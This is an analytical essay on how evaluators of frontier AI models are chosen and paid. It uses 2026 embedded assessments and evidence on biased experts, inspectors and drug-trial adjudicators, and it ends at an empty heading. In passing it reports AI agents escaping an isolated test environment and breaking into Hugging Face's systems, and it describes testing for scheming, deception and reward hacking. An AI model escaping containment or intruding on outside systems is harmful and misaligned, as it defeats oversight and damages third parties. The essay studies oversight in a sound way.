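# Who should choose the evaluators of frontier AI systems, and how

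## How frontier AI evaluators are chosen now

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who supervise them. They also let some outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, run tests. Their findings often appear in the documents that developers publish with a new model. OpenAI says it has given outsiders early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. Legislators have begun to include these evaluators in legislation, but in most cases the developer still chooses the evaluator and decides much else about the evaluation.

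### Evaluations, audits and embedded assessments

A third-party evaluation of a frontier model is a test of the model, or a review of the developer's own tests, by an organisation outside the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, describes several uses for these evaluations. An outside organisation can confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or by checking whether the results support the conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, did similar work in May 2026 when it reviewed one section of Anthropic's risk report on itself. An outside organisation can also use its own methods to test whether a safety claim holds up. It can also provide the developer with expertise or extra staff, which is closer to hiring a specialist than to submitting to a check. The Forum acknowledges that this use is "less about evaluating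 claims".

The developer's own staff carry out the main risk assessment. They judge whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead. The Forum holds that outside work complements this process rather than replacing it. Internal teams know the system far better and can test it throughout training, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Most outside evaluators have worked through an API, which lets them send a model prompts and read its answers but not see the systems around it. Until recently they often received only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo is itself an evaluator, specialising in AI deception, and would gain from deeper access.

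An audit, by contrast, checks whether a company follows the law or its own published safety policy. A developer can ignore its own procedures even when its model passes every test, and audits are meant to catch this. The Forum leaves auditing out of its account of third-party assessment. In practice, an assessment can have features of both an evaluation and an audit. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than any one product, as an auditor would, but it was estimating a risk, and there was no rulebook to check compliance against.

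*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as an evaluation in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work this way. The argument for doing the same in AI is that some of the most serious risks arise before a model is released, when the developer uses it internally to write code and do research. Whether the developer would notice the model misbehaving depends on its monitoring, permissions and habits, which an outsider with only API access can't see.

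### The powers inside "choosing"

A developer's choice of evaluator involves at least seven decisions: whether an assessment happens at all, who does it, what it covers, what the evaluator may see, how long the work lasts, who pays, and what is made public. Different parties can make these decisions. For example, a regulator could name the evaluator but leave the company free to limit it to two weeks and one model.

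Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models, has published its terms with OpenAI in enough detail to show which powers each side has. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes an agreement to review the tests that OpenAI runs on its own models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task as intended).

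| Power | Terms of the Transluce pilot |
|---|---|
| Whether it happens | By agreement; both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details |
| Who does it | Transluce, with staff whom OpenAI reviews and approves; OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Scope | OpenAI's alignment tests on models after their main training |
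| Access | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Time | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Price | No payment to Transluce or its staff; OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace |
| Publication | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

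Transluce keeps some leverage because it will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and it can say when a restriction affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. But none of these powers lets Transluce obtain something that OpenAI decides to withhold.

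Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who tests, who pays, what the public sees and how everyone interprets the results. Several of these writers work for organisations in the evaluation business, so they have an interest in giving it a larger role. But the developers' own documents describe much the same arrangement, leaving each company to decide when its conditions for outside testing are met. Charnock and colleagues record that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

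Developers have a reason for this. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies time outside assessments and set their depth to make a meaningful result most likely, given the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. A model far below any danger threshold may not merit weeks of outside work, and the developer is best placed to know where its model stands. The Forum adds that few organisations can yet do the work rigorously and securely. These are fair reasons to give a developer a say in timing and security, but not to give it all the other powers too.

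So far, the law has addressed only whether developers use outside evaluators, not who chooses them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to use qualified external evaluators, and an Illinois statute will require large developers to commission a yearly audit from 2028. Even under the Illinois statute, the developer hires its own auditor.

Control over price is the weakest of developers' powers over evaluators, because some evaluators refuse payment. Some AI developers do choose and pay their own evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues distinguish these engagements from those that developers merely agree to host. METR and Transluce belong to the second group. An evaluator that declines a fee is still subject to the developer's other powers, including control over time. Kalkar and colleagues also cite reports that developers have demanded very fast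 turnarounds, which leave an evaluator little chance to reach a confident conclusion.

### The main evaluators and their money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the organisation that appears most often in the events of 2026. It is funded mainly by donations. Its listed funders are the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, several pooled funds, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it also declines donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction.

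It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Testing a frontier model means running it at length, and one investigation in the summer of 2026 used about $400,000 worth of tokens. An evaluator that had to buy that much use would need a far bigger budget, so a developer that supplies it free also decides how much testing gets done.

Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its assessments appear in the system cards that developers publish with new models. In July 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Apollo also offers a monitoring tool and has done joint research with OpenAI on training methods meant to prevent scheming, so it is OpenAI's research partner as well as an evaluator of its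 models.

Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are untrustworthy. It was involved in the 2026 engagements through its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on one under contract to METR and is now on METR's staff list. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, covers biological risks. Charnock and colleagues cite it among the evaluators that have tested versions of models with the usual refusals removed. These versions show what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

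Government institutes make up the rest of the specialist field. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, run on public money, so no developer sets their budgets. The British institute is also a donor to and partner of METR, a private evaluator.

Commercial firms increasingly evaluate AI systems. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen does so for clients, and that some White House officials and AI executives regard the established safety groups as too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead investigators in METR's summer engagement at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation; METR says he joined after the investigation ended. People in the field answer that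 it has always been small, and that former developer staff are well suited to judging what models can do. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, tracing industry influence through billionaire donors and their foundations as well as through staff moves. He therefore does not think refusing company money is enough to show that an evaluator is independent.

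### Engagements and promises in 2026

The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer took place at Anthropic, which hosted it voluntarily. One METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues describe the assessment as a pilot.

The next case followed an accident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and Greenblatt while its own inquiry was still running. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the plan was for two days on the premises at the end of July. After the team raised questions about how OpenAI had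 assembled the data, OpenAI invited it back for two days in early August, then for two more in the middle of the month to work on a fuller set of transcripts. METR says the extra visits greatly strengthened the report.

OpenAI set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's handling of its inquiry and its planned fixes. METR took no payment but used the free credits mentioned above. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could publish a general description of the scope and terms, but kept the right to redact any other non-public information. METR stated at the start of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to METR's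 conclusions beyond what the text noted.

METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with developers, and that the team knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission carries weight because METR made it voluntarily, and because METR takes no company money but still had future invitations at stake.

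In September the chief executives made larger promises. On the 12th, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that called on the industry to improve AI more slowly and proposed embedded evaluators to verify that companies were doing so. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Amodei offered evaluators the right to publish and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

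Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk come to see the staff as friends and find it hard to criticise them. He also said that auditors need access to people above all, which is hard to give them without the badge and the desk. The promises did not say who would select the evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the programme might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions.

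The US government showed little interest in choosing the evaluators. Curi reported in mid-September that the White House had a voluntary framework for AI and preferred that the industry find ways to police itself. One official said that the companies had to agree among themselves on what they wanted. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models.

Developers began to fill the gap. Within days, OpenAI had published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to launch what Kalkar and colleagues call a full-service evaluation practice. If that practice assesses Anthropic, the company will have helped create its evaluator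 as well as choose it.

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first participants: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling commitments to the US administration under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement, and did not mention Altman's September pledge.

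The four engagements differ a good deal:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The agreement fixes the run and the resources. Within them METR sets its own priorities.
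- Transluce works to the terms in the table above.
- Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it fits the Frontier Model Forum's description of supplementary expertise better than it fits any notion of an outside check.

Several AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the summer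 investigators until the company fired him and two other safety staff. He called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The critics are right on the narrow question of access, since Transluce itself says the access it negotiated is not comparable to employee-like access. It is still more than outside evaluators had a year earlier, and no law compelled OpenAI to offer it. Under the present system, a chief executive can publicly promise a level of access and the company can then privately negotiate a lower one, as happened between September and November. Evaluators can only accept the lower level or go without. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were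 doing was good but rested only on their goodwill.

We cannot tell from the engagements of 2026 what would change if someone else held these powers. That would require comparing two evaluators, one chosen by the developer and one not, who examined the same system with the same access, and none of these engagements worked that way. Researchers have been able to make comparisons of this kind in older fields, where companies have hired their own evaluators for decades.

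## How choosing and paying an evaluator can change its findings

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can end up with a more favourable report even if nobody lies. It may pick an evaluator whose methods rarely find problems, or keep a strict one away from the part of the system where the problems are. The evaluator may also be swayed by its current fee, the prospect of more work, or the hope of a paid job at the company later. These influences leave different traces in the record and need different remedies.

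### Picking a lenient evaluator

Some evaluators want strong evidence before they call a model dangerous, while others want it before they call a model safe. A developer that knows their past work can hire the one it will most easily satisfy. That choice can change the findings even if the evaluator reports exactly what it believes.

Lawyers have the same opportunity when they hire expert witnesses. A team at John Jay College studied how they use it, and reported the results on Grantome, a database of research grants. Attorneys read the résumés of six experts who varied in expertise and bias. They rated the highly biased experts as more desirable than the impartial ones, yet 56% chose an expert with high credibility and low bias. An attorney has to persuade a jury, and an obviously partisan witness may not help. A developer faces similar pressure to choose a credible evaluator only if its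 audience can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one.

Experts also choose whom they will work for, and their choices can reflect their own views. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whom they would work for in death penalty cases. Most (68%) would accept work from the prosecution, the defence or the court. About 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. The psychologists who refused only the prosecution were more opposed to the death penalty, averaging 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support, against 3.3 for those who would work for any of the three. Something similar could happen in AI without any developer intending it, if the evaluators who accept a company's confidentiality terms worry less about its models than those who refuse them.

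If lenient findings result from the choice of evaluator rather than from paying it, the evaluator was already lenient before it was hired. Its earlier findings, including those about models that nobody paid it to test, will be milder than other evaluators' findings about the same models.

### The allegiance effect

Hiring can also shift the judgement of an expert who had no prior leaning. Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini, two American forensic psychologists, had seen signs of this in court cases about sex offenders. Experts on opposing sides scored the same offenders with the same instruments, and the scores tended to favour the side that had hired the expert. But they point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014) that court records can't show why. The attorneys might have picked experts who already agreed with them.

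*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two instruments for assessing offenders, in return for a day of paid consulting. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) is scored out of 40 and requires a good deal of judgement, for example about whether someone is "glib". The Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending, requires less judgement. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 experts from 15 states took the training and 108 came back three weeks later to do the consulting.

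For the fake consulting job, each expert spent 15 minutes with a real lawyer, who posed as working for either a public defender service or a special prosecution unit. As a defender, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and as a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his unit brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. In both roles he hinted at future work. The experts then scored up to four offenders from case files, for $400, without knowing that everyone had the same files.

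The researchers had decided at random which side each expert would believe they were working for. Neither the lawyer nor the expert had any say, so harsh and lenient scorers should have been spread about evenly between the two groups. Any difference in scores larger than chance would explain therefore had to arise after the assignment, which let the experiment separate the effect of allegiance from that of selection.

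*Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) found that the prosecution group's average PCL-R score on the three main cases was about three points above the defence group's. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, to imitate a trial with one expert on each side. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. Six points can matter in court, because a score of 30 or more usually counts as dangerous. Differences on the Static-99R were in the same direction but smaller, and were statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

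Murrie and colleagues report the size of the effect as *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within a group:

*d* = (average prosecution score − average defence score) / standard deviation

The largest *d* was 0.85. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average prosecution expert scored the offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. A randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% in an unbiased process.

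The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* stresses that not every expert was biased. In one case the prosecution experts' scores ran from about 12 to 35 and the defence experts' from about 17 to 34, so many prosecution experts were more lenient than many defence experts. The average difference between the sides was not due to a handful of extreme partisans. The researchers looked for traits that would predict which experts would be swayed and found none, and the experts couldn't identify them either. Murrie told Childress (2013), in *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?*, that everybody saw allegiance as a problem but "almost nobody thought that it was their problem". An evaluator's sincere assurance that the client makes no difference is therefore weak evidence of impartiality.

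The experiment is a limited guide to AI evaluation. It tested a side, a fee, a partisan briefing and a hint of future work together, so it can't show which of them swayed the experts. It also had no neutral group, so the 0.85 is the distance between two opposing sides, and an evaluator working for a developer might drift from a neutral judgement by less than that. But the effect could also be larger for AI evaluators, because these experts spent 15 minutes with their supposed client, while Apollo's team is due to spend four months at OpenAI.

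Later experiments have had mixed results. The John Jay team compared experts hired by one side with experts appointed by a court, and found that the court's experts were less biased. Requiring opposing experts to write a joint report and testify together did not reduce the bias. Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter asked 100 experts to review a police interview with a child. When the interview was reasonably sound, the experts' planned testimony favoured the side that had approached them, but when it was plainly bad, experts on both sides concentrated on its faults. Palo Alto University's summary of this experiment is titled *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, which is closer to the opposite of the result.

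*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports an online study in Germany with 159 psychologists and psychology students. The researchers told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them to judge whether an allegation of abuse was credible. The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but the defence's experts put more weight on facts that undermined the allegation than the alleged victim's lawyer's experts did. This difference was modest and only just significant, and a structured method for weighing competing explanations did not remove it.

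The experiments suggest that allegiance does affect evaluators' findings, though not consistently, and that it has most effect where the evidence leaves room for judgement. In AI, it would therefore be more likely to affect judgements about whether a model's written reasoning shows an intent to deceive, or how alarming a report's summary should sound, than findings about whether the model completed a hacking task.

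An outsider can look for allegiance by giving the same evidence to someone with no client. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, tried this with 44 offenders whom opposing experts had scored in court. Two independent raters agreed with each other almost perfectly, at 0.95 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Their agreement with the state's experts was 0.29, and with the defence's 0.14. Allegiance may not explain the whole difference, because the raters worked from files alone and also gave higher scores than the experts did in cases without an opposing expert. A gap that changes direction when the client changes would be clearer evidence of allegiance.

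### Hope of repeat business

An evaluator that wants more work from a client has a reason to keep that client happy. Vehicle inspection provides unusually extensive evidence of this, because many governments license private garages to test cars and let drivers choose among them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The effect was stronger for older cars, whose tests are easier to manipulate. New garages, which had not yet built up a customer base, were especially lenient, while garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.

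The New York study observed existing levels of competition rather than setting them experimentally, but it shows that differences between the cars are very unlikely to explain the pattern. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a similar pattern in Chile, where inspectors began to misreport as soon as they had to compete for customers. Giving each local market to a single inspector lowered approval rates and cut vehicle emissions without making the service worse.

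Having more AI evaluators would add expertise and capacity, but if developers still chose among them, it would also make it easier to replace an evaluator that delivered bad news. An AI evaluator with four or five possible clients could lose a large part of its income this way, whereas a garage that fails a car at inspection loses one customer among hundreds.

A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows when fees would win. Imagine an evaluator that cares about nothing but money and has found something bad. Let *p* be the chance that someone discovers it hid the finding, *L* the loss it would then suffer, and *F* the future fees it would give up by being honest. It reports the finding only if

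*p* × *L* > *F*

Suppose an evaluator would lose $3 million in future fees by reporting a finding. If it hides the finding, it has a 5% chance of being discovered and losing $20 million. The expected loss from hiding is $1 million, which is less than the fees, so the evaluator hides the finding. Reporting would become the better financial choice if the chance of discovery rose above 15%, or the loss above $60 million. It would also become the better choice if future work didn't depend on findings, as economists arranged for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The evaluator would then lose no fees by reporting, so even a 5% chance of discovery would be enough.

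This calculation will overstate the danger for many evaluators because it leaves out other reasons to report the finding. Many would report it because their professional ethics require it. A reputation for toughness can also attract donors, public contracts and clients who need the public to believe them, so an evaluator may benefit from honesty even when nobody would have discovered the lie. The calculation also assumes a conscious decision, which Murrie's experts don't seem to have made. The model can still apply to evaluators that refuse fees. For a nonprofit such as METR, *F* can stand for future invitations.

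Evaluators that want repeat business can be more lenient with their most valuable clients. *Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) found that credit rating agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that agencies were especially reluctant to make costly downgrades of their most profitable clients. For AI, an outsider would also want to know which evaluators developers invite back. If developers tend to drop evaluators after critical reports, the remaining evaluators will know that criticism could lose them work.

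### Evaluator shopping

A developer doesn't need a lenient evaluator if it can ask several and publish only the answer it likes. In accounting, this is called audit shopping. New York drivers have a mild version of this option, since they can take a car that fails inspection to a different garage for the retest.

Here is a second illustration. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing any one evaluator, perhaps because the dangerous behaviour is rare and a short test often misses it. The developer consults *k* evaluators, whose errors are independent, and shows the public only the best result. It comes away empty-handed only if all of them fail the system, which has a probability of 0.8 multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that it gets at least one pass is

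1 − 0.8^*k*

The figure is 20% with one evaluator, 49% with three, and 67% with five. Every evaluator in this example is honest and equally strict.

Shopping also makes a pass less informative when the system is safe. Suppose that any one evaluator passes a safe system 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, and that a reader initially thinks the system is as likely to be safe as not. If the developer consulted a single evaluator and had to publish the result, a pass should raise the reader's confidence that the system is safe to 80%. If the developer could publish the best of five results, a pass should raise it only to about 60%. Honest developers' passes are therefore less convincing too, unless they can prove that they didn't shop.

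This result depends heavily on the assumption that the evaluators' judgments are independent. Evaluators who share methods and training will tend to miss the same things, and if they all made identical mistakes, the chance of a pass would stay at 20% however many the developer asked. Frontier evaluations are also slow and few organisations can do them, so a developer would struggle to commission five in secret before a release. An evaluator might refuse, on grounds of professional ethics, a contract that let the client bury its report, and the developer's public reputation could suffer if buried reports leaked. But a developer can shop around without waiting for finished reports, by asking several evaluators for their preliminary views or proposed methods and signing with the one that seems most likely to produce a favourable finding.

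Evidence that a developer has shopped for a favourable evaluator consists mostly of gaps, such as engagements that began but never produced a report. A change of evaluator soon after a draft finding is another possible sign. With enough data, an outsider could also check whether the reports that developers publish are more favourable than the full set that evaluators wrote, but that comparison requires a record of every evaluation that started.

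### Later jobs and growing familiarity

People who evaluate a developer may hope to work there one day, which could lead them to soften their findings. Individuals can have this incentive even if their organisation takes no money from the company. Murrie's experiment supports the idea only indirectly, since the lawyer hinted at more consulting rather than a permanent job. The hope of a job could also make evaluators more critical, because a developer's safety team wants people who can find serious flaws, and finding one is a good way to impress it. To see which effect is stronger, an outsider would need to know who worked on each report and where they went next. It would be suspicious if someone's findings about a future employer softened shortly before the move, while their findings about other companies and the findings of colleagues who stayed did not.

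Familiarity with a company can change an evaluator's findings even without personal ambition. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers to multinational companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the same supplier before, and when the supplier, rather than the company buying its goods, paid for the audit. Auditors who return to a supplier may come to see things as its managers do, or they may keep checking what they checked last time and miss new problems. The first explanation is close to Maurice Chiodo's worry about evaluators who have a desk at an AI company and befriend its staff.

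A fall in reported violations could also mean that the supplier fixed them. A new evaluator can help test this. If they find long-standing problems that the returning evaluator had stopped mentioning, familiarity is the more likely explanation. But new evaluators have weaknesses too. Short and colleagues found that less experienced and less well-trained teams also reported fewer violations, and a frontier developer's internal systems take far longer to learn than a factory floor. METR's team got more out of OpenAI on its second and third visits than on its first.

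### Control of scope and access

An evaluator can resist every pressure described so far and still produce a misleading report, because it can only report on what it sees. Suppose a system has ten components, one of which has a serious flaw, and an evaluator spots the flaw 90% of the time if it examines the right component. If it picks five components at random, it has a 45% chance of finding the flaw. If the developer knows where the flaw is and offers only five of the others, the evaluator has no chance of finding it, even though its report will be accurate about everything it covers.

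This can happen even if the developer isn't hiding anything. It may choose the components that are easiest to share securely, or those its own staff understand best, and these may well be the safest ones. Limited time can have the same effect, because rare behaviour takes many trials to find. So can the selection of documents and data, such as the first set of transcripts that OpenAI gave METR's team in the summer.

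What a client tells an evaluator beforehand may influence the evaluator even if they later see all the evidence. In Otzipka and Volbert's study, all the experts read the same case file, but the defence's experts received a letter giving only reasons to doubt the allegation, while the court's experts received one presenting both sides. The defence's experts rated the case as easier to judge, by about 13 points out of 100. This comparison was exploratory, and the experiment changed the client and the letter together, so the letter may not be the cause. The result is still a plausible reason for concern when an evaluator's first week consists of presentations by the developer's staff.

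To detect this kind of bias, an outsider has to compare the report's scope with the places where harm could arise. One warning sign is that the developer's own risk assessment treats internal use as the main danger, but the outside evaluator saw only the public model. Another is that serious incidents keep occurring in areas that evaluators asked to examine and could not. Transluce's plan to publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined would give outsiders the list they need for this check.

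## Sponsor-chosen adjudicators in drug trials

In many large drug trials, two sets of people judge each important event, so outsiders can check one set's findings against the other's. A hospital doctor first decides whether a patient has had, say, a heart attack. A committee of outside experts then reviews the case and makes the decision that counts in the results, a step called adjudication. The trial's sponsor, often the company that makes the drug, may help choose the committee's members. In PLATO, a trial of a heart drug, the committee's decisions changed an inconclusive result into one that clearly favoured the sponsor. Critics and defenders of the trial have disagreed about why for well over a decade.

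### From the hospital to the committee

Farrant, Easton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*, set out the procedure for POINT, a trial in 4,881 people who had just had a minor stroke or a mini-stroke. All of them took aspirin. About half also took clopidogrel, a drug that helps prevent clots, and the rest took a placebo. When one of these patients seemed to have had another stroke, a heart attack or a serious bleed, the case went through these steps:

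1. The hospital doctor reported the event on a standard form, using definitions from the trial's protocol.
2. The hospital uploaded a file with a checklist, a short account of what happened, and redacted copies of discharge summaries, specialists' notes, scan reports and laboratory results.
3. Software picked two adjudicators at random from those who covered that type of event.
4. Each adjudicator classified the event independently, without knowing which treatment the patient had received.
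5. If the two disagreed, a third adjudicator judged the case. If the third disagreed with both, the committee's chair decided.

Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, give two reasons for using central adjudicators. Doctors at hundreds of hospitals will apply the same definition in different ways, and a small central team should be more consistent. Some doctors may also know which treatment a patient received and let that influence their judgment. Adjudicators should be blinded, meaning that they are not told which treatment the patient received.

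The committee still depends on the hospital for its evidence. POINT's adjudicators could not directly ask a hospital doctor for more information, and the trial did not resend them settled cases to check whether they would reach the same decision. In some trials, the committee reviews only the events that hospitals report, while in others it reviews additional cases or every patient in the trial.

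Regulators leave much of the adjudication process to the people running the trial. Farrant and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there were no specific requirements or definitive recommendations for establishing which events had occurred. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provided a basis for adjudication, and both the FDA and its European counterpart cared a great deal about consistent and unbiased reporting. A sponsor could meet that aim in many ways, including by helping to pick the adjudication committee.

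### The PLATO result

The PLATO trial compared ticagrelor, an anti-clotting drug made by AstraZeneca, with the older drug clopidogrel. It enrolled 18,624 patients in 43 countries who had come to hospital with a heart attack or unstable angina, a type of chest pain that can precede a heart attack. The primary endpoint was whether a patient died of a vascular cause or had a heart attack or stroke.

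The trial's leaders reported in 2009 that this happened within a year to 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7% of those on clopidogrel. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of events in one group divided by the rate in the other, was 0.84, so patients on ticagrelor had events at a 16% lower rate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.77 to 0.92. The result was statistically significant because that range excludes 1, the value that would mean no difference.

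Those figures are based on the committee's decisions. *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues, 2025), citing FDA reviews, gives a hazard ratio of 0.92 and a p-value of 0.095 for the events that hospitals reported. If the drugs were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large nearly one time in ten. The hospital-reported results still favoured ticagrelor, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

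Heart attacks account for much of the change. In *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, a BMJ investigation, Doshi (2024) used FDA records to confirm the counts in the first row below. The second row comes from *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication*, a study by the trial's leaders that covers a wider set of heart attacks.

| | Ticagrelor: hospitals | Ticagrelor: committee | Clopidogrel: hospitals | Clopidogrel: committee |
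|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a heart attack, as counted for the main result | 504 | 504 | 548 | 593 |
| All heart attacks recorded | 580 | 610 | 618 | 689 |

The first row shows only the net change in each group's heart attacks, which appears to favor ticagrelor. Victor Serebruany, a platelet specialist at Johns Hopkins University and the trial's most persistent critic, alleged in a lawsuit that the adjudicators had added 45 heart attacks to the clopidogrel group and none to the ticagrelor group. The committee could, however, have added some heart attacks to the ticagrelor group and removed just as many, leaving the total unchanged. In the wider count, both groups' totals rose.

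PLATO's committee also had a legitimate way to find heart attacks that hospitals had missed, because abnormal blood tests could trigger a review even if the hospital hadn't reported an event. In CHAMPION PHOENIX, a trial of another anti-clotting drug, a central committee also found additional heart attacks that mattered for patients' prospects, as the title of *Central Adjudication Identified Additional and Prognostically Important Myocardial Infarctions* (2019) indicates.

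This explains the rise in the totals better than it explains the difference between the groups. If the hospitals had missed the same share of heart attacks in each group, the net increase of 101 in the wider count would have split about 52 to 49, but clopidogrel's total rose by 71 and ticagrelor's by 30. The effect on the estimated benefit was modest, however. For all heart attacks, the trial leaders' study gives a hazard ratio of 0.84 based on the committee's decisions and 0.88 based on the hospitals' reports.

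### Who chose the committee

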